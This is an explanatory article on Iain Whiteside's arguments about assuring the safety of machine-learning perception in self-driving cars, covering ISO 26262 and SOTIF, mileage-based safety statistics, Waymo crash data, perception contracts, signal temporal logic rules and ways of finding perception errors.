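# Iain Whiteside on safety arguments for machine-learning perception in self-driving cars

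## Why learned perception does not fit requirements-based safety standards

Iain Whiteside is a computer scientist known for his work on safety assurance for self-driving cars, which means showing with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. He started in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. He completed his doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Proofs*, in 2013, according to *Proof Engineering*, a University of Edinburgh page by David Aspinall. The thesis was about interactive theorem proving, where a person writes a proof as a script and a computer checks every step. Long scripts become as hard to maintain as long programs, and *Towards formal proof script refactoring* (Whiteside, Aspinall and colleagues, 2011) defines several ways to restructure them and proves those methods correct. Whiteside then researched structured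 safety cases with NASA and worked at Newcastle University before joining Five, a British self-driving company. By February 2022 he was its principal scientist and director of assurance. Bosch bought Five that year, and Five now describes itself as part of Bosch Mobility, where it leads work on cloud-based simulation for testing automated driving.

His fullest public account of perception is a two-part interview from that February on the podcast Building Better Systems. The first part, *Autonomous Driving*, covers mostly planning and the rules of the road. The second, *The Twists and Turns of Validating Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, covers the neural networks that interpret sensor data, which he considers the harder problem. Safety engineers normally check software against written requirements, but nobody knows how to write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian.

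Whiteside divides a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing, or perception, turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, speed, heading and type. Planning uses that list to choose a path, and acting converts the path into acceleration and steering angles, which is much more classical engineering. Perception relies on deep neural networks, and Whiteside assumes their output will always contain errors. Planning has to leave a margin for these errors, just as a driver stays farther back from a car whose speed is hard to judge. Whiteside would set the size of that margin with a perception contract, a stated limit on perception errors in each kind of situation.

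### From hazard to test

Developers of dangerous machinery often have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk, since, as Whiteside remarked, the safest autonomous car would never leave its parking space. The stated environment for a self-driving car is its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. Evidence gathered on dry streets in Phoenix therefore does not support a claim that the car is safe on Scottish lanes in sleet.

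Two international standards shape the safety argument for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the design is inadequate or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. For example, SOTIF applies when a camera works properly but the network processing its images overlooks a man in a dark coat.

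Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, described how ISO 26262 leads from a danger on the road to a line of tested code. Their account is Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. A conventional function that keeps the car's distance would pass through these steps:

1. Engineers identify a hazard, here following another vehicle too closely, and assess its risk. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (lowest) to D (highest), which determines how rigorous the later work must be.
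2. They write a safety goal that addresses the hazard: the car shall keep a safe gap.
3. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on hardware and software. A software requirement might be to request braking within a tenth of a second whenever the measured gap drops below a given function of speed.
4. Designers lay out the software and programmers write its units, while reviewers verify each level of the design against the level above.
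5. Testers run the units, then the assembled software, then the software embedded in the vehicle's system, each time against the matching specification.

The finished safety case lets a reader trace any piece of the software back to the hazard that made it necessary. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 83 methods for this work, from naming conventions to ways of deriving test cases. The standard relies on the principle that enough rigour in development brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, rather than setting a permitted error rate for software. Most of that rigour consists of checking things against their specifications.

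### What a labelled data set leaves out

A car detector is harder to specify than the gap-keeping function. Whiteside states the detector's requirement simply, as detecting every car in the scene, but the next refinement fails because no engineer can turn "car" into rules about pixels. Developers therefore collect images, pay people to draw a box around each car, and choose a cost function, a formula that scores how far the network's boxes are from the human-drawn ones. The requirement is then only implicit in the examples and the formula.

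For N images x with human labels y, a network f and a cost function ℓ, training adjusts the network to lower the average

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Developers then compute the same average on images they held back from training. That test score estimates how well the network will do on further images from the same distribution (the same mix of places, seasons, lighting and road users). A safety requirement, however, applies to every scene in the ODD, including scenes that nobody photographed. If one test image in ten thousand shows a person in a wheelchair, a network that misses every such person lowers its test score by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

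Whiteside asks separately whether the network fits the distribution of the data and whether that distribution represents the world in which the car drives. His example is a data set collected in summer. When winter comes and pedestrians put on hats and scarves, detection accuracy drops badly, although the network fits its training data as well as before.

Salay and Czarnecki accept that ordinary programs also have bugs, and therefore an error rate. But they argue that the writer of a specification commits to something about a potentially infinite set of inputs, and reviewers and testers can then check the program against that commitment. A training set is finite, may not be representative, and tends to have the fewest examples of dangerous cases, because those are rare. Training also does not count as verification, because a trained model agrees with its examples more or less by construction.

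They assessed Part 6 clause by clause, using the 2011 edition of the standard. Some clauses, such as those on strong typing and style guides, assume a programmer writing in a language, and dropping them does little harm. The important clause requires developers to specify each software unit's behaviour in enough detail to implement it. They concluded that developers cannot directly satisfy this clause for pedestrian recognition. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a rule based on that description leaves out wheelchair users. "Less than eight feet tall" covers nearly every pedestrian but also most other objects in the street. The first rule also depends on words like "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

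Salay and Czarnecki also judged which of the recommended methods would still work, counting highly recommended methods twice. Without a specification, but with a program that people can read, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would still work. With a specification but an unreadable program, the figures were 26% and 97%. A deep network for perception lacks both a specification and a readable program. They did not score that combination, but it cannot do better than the lower figure for each activity, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would still work. These shares do not measure how many real faults the lost methods would have caught.

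They proposed that developers write the strongest partial specification they could, meaning a set of checkable properties short of a full definition, and add requirements on the data set. Developers would also use machine learning only where a programmed component would not do. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified, with lidar or radar and signal processing, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot, and a car that brakes for every obstacle may not need the second requirement. Whiteside later used the term "partial specification", crediting researchers at Waterloo. The 2018 assessment is now dated, since ISO has published ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically about AI in road vehicles. But the problem the assessment identified remains, because people still cannot write rules that fully define some of the concepts they recognise.

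SOTIF seems suited to the problem, since a network that misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. It requires developers to look for limitations of sensors and algorithms, work out which conditions trigger them, and test the vehicle in those conditions. But Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the standard was still in preparation, observed that it handled such limitations in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle-level testing, and had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262 for the software itself. SOTIF also requires developers to set measurable acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, but leaves them to work out and defend how a target for the whole vehicle translates into, for example, a limit on missed pedestrians at 40 metres in rain.

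### How many miles would prove it

Whiteside told Building Better Systems that the statistics make it impractical to use crash counts in place of a specification. A developer would have to keep the car on the road with a safety driver until its record was better than a human's.

Assume that crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of covering m miles without one is e^(−rm). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, a developer needs this chance to be no greater than 1 − C, which gives

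m = −ln(1 − C) / r.

Whiteside, speaking from memory, put Britain's crash rate at one per 10 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car crashes no more often than that, it must drive about three times as far, 30 million miles, without a crash. A single crash raises the total to about 47 million. Simon Burton, then a safety director at Bosch, did the same calculation with German statistics in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). At one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, the car must drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision.

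Thirty million miles is a lot for a test programme, but it is roughly a thousandth of the "tens of billions" that Whiteside cites. A stricter confidence requirement cannot explain the difference, though Whiteside offers that explanation in the interview, where he asks for two or three nines. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% only increases the required distance from 30 million miles to 69 million, because the distance grows logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks.

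The billions come from two stiffer demands, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation examined in their 2016 study *Driving to Safety*. (Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes its abstract in a discussion of whether crash comparisons can settle public policy.) One is to count deaths, which are far rarer than crashes. The American rate has stayed at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The other is to prove a modest improvement over human drivers, which means telling two similar rates apart. If humans have rate r₀ and the car has the lower rate r₁, the distance is roughly

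m = r₁(1.645 + 0.842)² / (r₀ − r₁)²,

where the two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the improvement multiplies the miles by more than four.

| What the developer wants to show | Human rate: 1 crash per 10 million miles | Human rate: 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
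| No worse than humans, no events seen, 95% confidence | 30 million miles | 270 million miles |
| The same, 99.9% confidence | 69 million | 630 million |
| 20% better than humans | 1.2 billion | 11 billion |
| 10% better than humans | 5.6 billion | 51 billion |

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance. So "tens of billions" is correct for a small improvement in the death rate but much too high for most other claims. The required mileage depends heavily on which event is counted. Americans have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and 1.6 million miles without such a crash would be enough to meet that benchmark.

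Burton added that, whatever the benchmark, the count goes back to zero whenever engineers change the driving function or its environment.

### What 271 million driverless miles change

When Whiteside gave his interview, no company had a driverless record long enough to test these calculations. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has one. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 82% fewer involving any injury. Human drivers would have had about 58 of the serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about three. Six months and 100 million miles earlier, Waymo had put the reduction in serious crashes at 92%.

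These are a company's figures about its own product, but it publishes the underlying data, and other evidence is consistent with them. In 2025, Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that insurance claims, which do not depend on anyone calling the police, fell by 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

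The most useful check is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with state police data. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. It also reports that results varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

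This weakens Whiteside's argument in one respect, because road miles can show that a deployed fleet crashes less than people do. Enormous distances are needed to demonstrate small improvements, but Waymo's improvement is large, so tens of millions of miles were enough to establish it for injuries. There is still little evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance at the national rate, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries.

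A second company cannot rely on this result, since its cars have different sensors, software and training data. Even Waymo cannot assume that the result holds in all conditions, because the human benchmark excludes freeways, the cities get no appreciable snow, and the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026).

The problem is clearest with software updates. Humans in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the formula above, a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week at its earlier update, so this would take more than three weeks of carrying the public. A start-up with a hundred cars would need most of a year. Waymo instead uses its safety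 framework and a safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough before deploying it, and describes the crash data as retrospective validation.

Crash counts also reveal little about perception. Whiteside told Building Better Systems that he estimates 99% of perception failures never become a failure of the whole vehicle, because the missed object is too far away or the error lasts only a moment. The same error might cause a crash if the objects were arranged slightly differently. His alternative to road miles was simulation, where testers can make every mile dangerous. ISO has now published a standard for showing that virtual test results can be trusted, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. But a simulated test still needs a pass mark, and for perception somebody first has to decide how large an error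 is too large.

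## The contract between perception and planning

Whiteside's perception contract would limit perception errors to what planning can tolerate. In the example he gave to Building Better Systems, the contract allows errors of up to 1 metre in dry weather and 10 metres in rain when perception estimates the distance to a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead. Planning therefore has to keep the car farther back and at a lower speed in rain.

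Others at Five held the same view. Its chief executive, Stan Boland, proposed a "perception system contract" at an industry conference, according to Moreton's *How can automakers make AI safe for drivers and pedestrians?*. A University of Edinburgh (2026) course also teaches that planning must accommodate imperfect perception, using slides with Five's 2020 copyright.

The contract splits the claim that the car drives safely into two. Developers have to show that the car is safe whenever perception's errors stay within the contract's limits, and that the errors do stay within them. Conventional methods can handle the first claim, which concerns distances, speeds and braking, but the second remains difficult because it concerns a neural network.

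### From an error limit to a speed

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle, reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If perception may overstate the distance by e metres, then at speed v the car needs a reported distance of at least

d = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 6) + e.

At 13.4 m/s (30 mph), the car travels 6.7 metres before it reacts and 15.0 metres while braking, or 21.7 metres in all. It therefore needs a reported distance of 22.7 metres in dry weather and 31.7 metres in rain. (Both are a little beyond Whiteside's 20 metres, so this assumes that his limits extend that far.)

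If the obstacle first appears in rain at a reported 22.7 metres, it may be only 12.7 metres away. The car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at 9.7 m/s (22 mph) or less. Rain also reduces braking, and with a deceleration of 4 m/s² the highest safe speed falls to 8.3 m/s.

Running the same calculation backwards gives a requirement on perception. If the car has to drive at 30 mph and perception reports obstacles from 25 metres, the error must not exceed 3.3 metres. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) similarly starts from an analysis of hazards in the ODD and works towards a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. Timing belongs in the contract because, at 30 mph, the car has moved 2.7 metres by the time a report is 0.2 seconds old.

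### Why the usual detection score is a poor contract

Computer-vision researchers usually score a detector by intersection over union, the area the network's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. They often count a detection as correct when the score reaches 50%, which Whiteside considers coarse.

Take a box seen from above, with the right size and heading but displaced lengthwise by s metres. If the vehicle is L metres long, the score is

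(L − s) / (L + s).

If a 4.5-metre car is detected 1.5 metres out of position, the intersection over union is 3/6, or 50%, so the detection passes even though it breaks a 1-metre limit. A 12-metre bus passes with an error of 4 metres. Raising the threshold to about 64% would enforce the 1-metre limit for the car but still allow an error of 2.7 metres for the bus.

The score also ignores the direction of the error. A box placed 1.5 metres too far away may cause a crash, while one placed 1.5 metres too near only makes the car brake early. The score can be too strict as well. If a car's detected box is off by 10 metres, it doesn't overlap the correct box and the car counts as missed, even though the rain contract permits that error and planning allows for it.

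Whiteside's alternative is a partial specification with tolerances that reflect the driving task. At 30 mph, a poor estimate of the size of a car 100 metres away does little harm, because there is time to get a better view. The same error at 20 metres is unacceptable. The car must also perceive a vehicle in its path more accurately than one on a separate carriageway. Five therefore records each object's type, its lane, and whether it is ahead, behind or parked, along with the time of day and the car's own speed. Engineers can then set a tolerance for each combination, such as one 10% looser for distant vehicles. They can also require consistency over time. Perception systems join detections from successive frames into a track for each object, and the system must not drop an object it has been tracking.

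### Rules that return a number

Five writes these properties, and its rules for driving, in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) uses STL to require that two cars always stay at least 2 metres apart. Besides a pass or fail, STL gives a robustness value, which is positive when the recorded behaviour keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The value is 1.2 if the closest distance between the cars is 3.2 metres, and −0.5 if it is 1.5 metres.

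The standard definitions build the value of a complicated rule from the values of its parts:

| Expression | When it is true | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ c | The quantity x is at least c | x − c |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two values |
| A implies B | A is false or B is true | The larger of B's value and minus A's value |
| always[a,b] A | A holds at every moment from a to b seconds ahead | The minimum of A's values in that interval |
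| eventually[a,b] A | A holds at some moment in the interval | The maximum of A's values in that interval |
| A until[a,b] B | B holds at some moment in the interval, and A holds up to then | For each moment, the smaller of B's value and A's lowest value before it; then the maximum of these |

Whiteside's dry-weather limit could read as follows, where d is the true distance and d̂ the reported one:

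always ((dry and d ≤ 20) implies |d̂ − d| ≤ 1).

If the car ahead is 12 metres away and perception misjudges the distance by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4 metres in three frames, the frames score 0.7, 0.2 and −0.4. The rule as a whole scores −0.4, the score of the worst frame.

These scores can understate the size of an error. A 3-metre perception error for a car 19.8 metres away scores only −0.2, because the rule would stop applying if the car were 0.2 metres farther away. To find the size of the error, engineers need to select the frames to which the rule applies and then measure the error in those frames.

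Whiteside's main driving example is a cut-in. The car is travelling at 70 mph when a slower vehicle moves into its lane. A self-driving car cannot prevent this, and it would be useless if it never overtook anyone for fear of it, so the rule covers only the response. The car must start braking within 0.5 seconds, keep braking until the gap is safe, and restore a safe gap within 3 seconds. He described the rule in words, which translate into STL roughly as

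always (cut-in implies (eventually[0,0.5] (braking until safe gap) and eventually[0,3] safe gap)).

Suppose the gap is 8 metres too short after the cut-in and still 1.5 metres too short at its widest in the next 3 seconds. The gap part of the rule then scores −1.5. The braking part is measured in different units, so engineers have to put both scores on a common scale before their minimum means much.

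Few engineers want to write such formulas by hand, so the company Five built a language on top of STL with a library of ready-made concepts. One is "lane change", which a user can define by sideways speed or by the moment a wheel touches the lane marking. Some rules came from United Nations regulations, which limit how hard a lane change may force other drivers to brake. Five also asked forensic crash investigators to judge example situations close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so that the investigators did not have to read temporal logic. Engineers generated the examples and sometimes adjusted the rule after the investigators had judged them.

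### Searching for the crash

A simulated cut-in has at least four settings: how far ahead the other vehicle starts, how much slower it travels, how close it is when it cuts in, and how fast it moves sideways. Testing every combination would take too long, but testing a few and inferring the results for the rest is unsafe, because a car that copes at 5 m/s and 6 m/s may still fail at 5.5 m/s.

Engineers use the robustness value to guide the search for failures. Whiteside compares this search to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Engineers change each setting slightly, see which change lowers the robustness value most, and move in that direction until the car fails. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between two safe runs, even if one missed a crash by centimetres.

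The search may find a crash that would almost never happen on a road, or one that not even a racing driver could avoid. Whiteside acknowledges both problems and says that developers need a model of how likely each scenario is and of which failures are acceptable. Innes and Ramamoorthy deal with likelihood. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of missing a car in each image, and a crash requires it to miss the car for a full second at 20 images per second, the chance of that is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, so ordinary simulation would never find it.

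They first trained a small model to imitate the errors of a real camera-based detector, given facts such as an object's type, position and how much of it is hidden. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) describes modelling of perception errors as part of Five's own testing too. Innes and Ramamoorthy then simulated a car following another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the leader braked suddenly. After each batch of 100 runs they took those with the lowest robustness values and made similar perception errors more common in the next batch. To undo this bias, they weighted each crash by its true probability p relative to its probability q under the altered sampling:

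estimated crash probability = (1/N) Σ p/q, summed over the runs that crashed.

In 10,000 ordinary simulations, there were no crashes. After ten rounds of adaptation, 52 of 100 runs crashed, and the estimated probability of a crash was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder method also produced many crashes, but they were so improbable that its estimate was around 10⁻⁴⁸. Even the better estimate is only a rough order of magnitude, because its standard error is almost as large as the estimate itself. The error model also leaves out weather and the detector's false positives, so it could not be used to test Whiteside's rain limit.

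### When the rules disagree

Whiteside (2019), in *towards a digital highway code*, aimed to turn Britain's Highway Code into formal rules that people could still inspect. He sorted its rules into risk reduction, normative rules, traffic flow, culture and "gotchas", and noted a tension with risk reduction. The Code also conflicts with ordinary driving. Under the Code, drivers should not flash their headlights as a message, but on narrow British roads they do so to let an oncoming car through.

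By 2022 Five had two ways of dealing with conflicts between rules. One was to write exceptions into a rule, such as staying in lane unless a crash is imminent, there is no time to brake and the next lane is free. The other was to label each rule as comfort, road law, safety or another category, and let the later analysis rank them. For example, a comfort rule might limit acceleration and braking to 3 m/s², while another rule gives the car 3 seconds to restore a safe gap of fixed length. Suppose a vehicle cuts in too close while travelling 10 m/s slower. The gap cannot grow until the speeds match, and after a 0.5-second reaction the car has only 2.5 seconds left. It would have to brake at more than 4 m/s², so it cannot keep both rules.

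Five's usual analysis counts a broken comfort rule as a fault only when the car was nowhere near breaking a safety rule. The robustness value measures how close the car came, but somebody still has to set the threshold. Ranking the rules does not help when two safety rules conflict, for instance when the car can neither stop in time nor leave its lane safely. Whiteside worried that as exceptions pile up, rules might contradict each other or leave some situations uncovered. Five had not met this on a large scale, but it had mostly modelled motorways, which have far fewer situations than cities.

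*Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) presents STL contracts that prevent collisions if every participant follows them. But when Five applied its own rules to human drivers recorded by its test cars, the drivers often broke them. A self-driving car's rules therefore have to work even when other drivers break the rules.

### Errors that the contract leaves out

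A contract protects the car only from the errors it covers. The distance rule above compares a reported distance with the true one, so it can't be checked for a vehicle that perception misses entirely. If engineers apply the rule only to detected vehicles, a network that detects nothing satisfies it. A usable contract also needs limits on missed objects, imaginary objects, and errors in speed, heading and type.

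Classification errors can be deadly. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, cite the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system kept changing her classification and so could not predict her path. They developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic to state requirements for consistent detection and classification. One requires that a newly detected object receive a class within a second and keep it until the object disappears. Another requires that each new object still be detected in the next two frames. When they checked six frames of a public driving data set, spanning a fifth of a second, the detector broke both requirements and reclassified one cyclist as a pedestrian.

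They say that STL cannot directly express requirements on perception, whereas Whiteside says that Five uses it for that purpose. Both can be right, because STL works on named signals, such as the distance error for object 1, which other software must first compute after matching objects between frames. A rule in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic can refer directly to "every object in the frame" and to overlapping boxes. Checking rules in the full language is slow, though a restricted version is efficient. The rules are also either true or false, so they give a search less guidance than a robustness value does. Some rules can be checked without knowing the correct answers. For example, if a cyclist is labelled a pedestrian for one frame, the change is evidence of a mistake whichever label is right.

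### Limits that hold only on past data

Whiteside himself raised the most serious objection, which is that perception may have kept its distance errors below 1 metre only in the data that engineers have seen so far. Later research has made the contract much more precise but has not removed this problem.

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues derive the limits from the controller instead of choosing them by hand. They first prove that the car would stay safe with perfect perception. The proof supplies an invariant, a condition that remains true at every step, such as the car being within its lane. They then allow any perception error that preserves the invariant. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. A learning program proposes a contract that fits the errors seen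 on a set of images. A verification program then either confirms that the contract preserves the invariant or returns a counterexample for the next attempt.

In symbols, let x be the car's true state and M(x) the set of reports that the contract allows in that state. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: perception's report always lies in M(x), in every environment that the contract covers.
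- Correctness: whenever the controller acts on a report in M(x), the car stays within the invariant.

Although software can prove correctness, developers can only test conformance. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove conformance, because no formal definition links every possible image to the true scene.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show what happens when conformance fails. The true state of a moving car is unknown, so their method finds all the states that could have produced the perception report, and the car acts on the most dangerous one. In the rain example, a reported 22.7 metres could mean anything from 12.7 to 32.7 metres, so the car would plan for 12.7. They learned the range of possible states from about 5,000 simulated observations and tested the method on lane-keeping and cruise control in 54 scenarios.

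With perfect perception, the simulated car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With real neural networks, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog, but in none of the other nine. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the average journey time. In the remaining 12, the true state fell outside the learned range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so about one observation in eleven broke the contract. The theorem guarantees safety only for a network that never breaks the contract.

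*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a route and a controller together using a calibrated limit on perception error, and its guarantee also holds only if that limit is valid. In a small-scale driving task, it was safe in every trial, compared with 93% for an earlier method.

A neural network may have no useful maximum error, since it will occasionally miss an object. One response is to replace the fixed limit with a probability. The University of Edinburgh slides cite a 2020 algorithm that calculates the chance of collision along a planned path when perception is uncertain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the whole system with ranges of probabilities, verifies that model, and then checks whether the model still fits the environment where the system will operate. This last check addresses Whiteside's objection most directly, because a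 model that agreed with past data has to be tested again in each new place.

The contract also makes such testing more efficient. A 3-metre error in the distance to a nearby car on a dry road breaks the contract even if no crash follows, and Astorga and colleagues point out that the same error might matter at another speed or on a wet road. Engineers can therefore learn from errors that did no harm, provided they can find out how far away the other car really was.

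## Evidence about training data, robustness and operating conditions

Whiteside told Building Better Systems that Five's cameras once picked up traffic lights that did not exist. At one time of year, the sun over Britain was at the right angle to cause lens flare, bright spots of scattered light in the picture. The spots looked a little like traffic lights and appeared at about the height of real ones. The car could check the camera against a map and other sensors, but the engineers had not anticipated the problem. Low sun, like the winter clothing in his other example, is part of the ODD of a car that drives in Britain all year, so a network trained on too few examples of either may break its contract in those conditions.

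Random driving fills such gaps slowly. If a condition occurs on one drive in a thousand, a thousand independent drives have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Real drives also aren't independent. For example, a thousand drives in July would include hardly any people wearing scarves.

Engineers can plan for conditions such as the seasons, but they can't list everything that affects a camera image. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out that the possible combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. They advise developers to use the ODD to decide where and when to record, and to rely on varied real-world recording to capture details that nobody thought to specify. Developers then have to argue that the risk from any remaining gaps in the data is small enough, and keep monitoring the cars in service.

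These researchers work at Bosch in Germany, and their paper lists 14 safety concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself and its evaluation. They use SOTIF's chain of causes to connect each concern to an accident. In the lens flare example, the training data lacks low-sun pictures, so the network can't tell a flare from a lamp. Low sun triggers this weakness, the network detects a traffic light that isn't there, and the car may brake for no reason. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, similarly apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the whole life of a data set, from collection and annotation to curation and maintenance.

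### Finding failures that caused no accident

Whiteside thinks a good test score shows only that a network is ready for trials on the road or in simulation, where engineers find out what their data lacked. Companies have traditionally relied on safety drivers, who report when the car does something unexpected or when they have to take over. Engineers then sort through the reports to see whether perception was at fault.

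This method finds only errors that changed how the car drove. Whiteside estimated that 99% of perception failures never become system failures. He gave no data for this estimate, but if it is about right, safety drivers notice at most about 1% of perception failures.

At the other extreme, a company could pay people to label every recording. If a camera takes 20 pictures a second, they would have to label 576,000 pictures from that camera for each eight-hour day.

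Whiteside looks for a middle way by using pseudo ground truth, an automatically produced estimate of what was in the scene. After the drive, larger neural networks process the recording and can use both earlier and later frames. If the car's network missed a van at 80 metres that is obvious at 20, the software can trace the van back to the earlier frames. Motional, another self-driving developer, explains that onboard perception has only milliseconds to respond and runs on a computer limited by cost and energy use. According to the patent-analysis company Patsnap, Five has a tool that compares pseudo ground truth with what the car perceived. It plots the errors on a timeline so that engineers can see which ones coincided with bad driving.

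| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-driver reports | Takeovers and odd events on test drives | Failures that affected the driving | Relatively low | Errors that happened to do no harm |
| Full human labelling | Every recorded frame | A precise list of errors | Very high | Labellers' mistakes |
| Pseudo ground truth | The whole recording, processed afterwards by larger networks | An estimated list of errors | Mostly computing time | Errors that both networks make |

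Whiteside treats breaches of the contract as leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before a crash happens. Breaches are also far more common than crashes, so their rate can be estimated more precisely. The random error in a count of k independent events is about 1/√k of the count, so a rate estimated from four system failures is uncertain by 50%, compared with 5% for a rate estimated from the 400 perception failures behind them.

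Reducing the number of breaches makes a car safer only if the eliminated breaches are the kind that lead to crashes. A new network might make a thousand fewer errors on distant vehicles but a few more on pedestrians 10 metres ahead. Engineers therefore have to count breaches separately for each situation, which the contract's tolerances allow them to do.

### When pseudo ground truth is wrong

A larger network that learned from the same pictures may have the same gaps. If neither network has seen enough winter clothing, both may miss the same pedestrian, and the comparison will show no error. Hindsight helps when an object becomes easier to recognise later in the recording, but not when the network fails to recognise it at any distance. Abrecht and colleagues' concern about label quality covers such automatic labels, and they warn that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than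 it is. Engineers could estimate how often the networks make the same error by having people label a random sample of the frames on which they agree.

Other researchers at Five developed a cheaper method that needs no second network. It is described in Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time*. A detector gives each candidate object a score between 0 and 1 and reports those above a threshold. The method treats the score as the probability that the object is real:

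1. It takes all the candidates, including those below the threshold.
2. It builds a possible correct answer by including each candidate with a probability equal to its score.
3. It compares the detector's report with this answer and counts the errors.
4. It repeats this ten times and averages the counts.

If three separate candidates score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector reports the first two. The expected number of false reports is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the expected number of missed objects is 0.3. Engineers can change what counts as a serious error, for example by giving more weight to objects that fill more of the image. Ayers and colleagues tested nine such definitions with four detectors on two public image datasets. Their method generally identified hard images better than two standard measures of uncertainty, often by a wide margin.

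But if the detector gives a lens flare a score of 0.99 as a traffic light, the flare adds only 0.01 to the expected errors, and a pedestrian for whom the detector produces no candidate adds nothing. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the detector is confidently wrong. They expect this to be rare because modern detectors are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects scored at 0.9 are real. Abrecht and colleagues say, however, that networks are typically poorly calibrated, and that their calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. Ayers and colleagues tested each detector on images from the same collection as its training images, so their results cannot show how the method works in unfamiliar conditions, where Whiteside most needs it.

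### Adding noise to the picture

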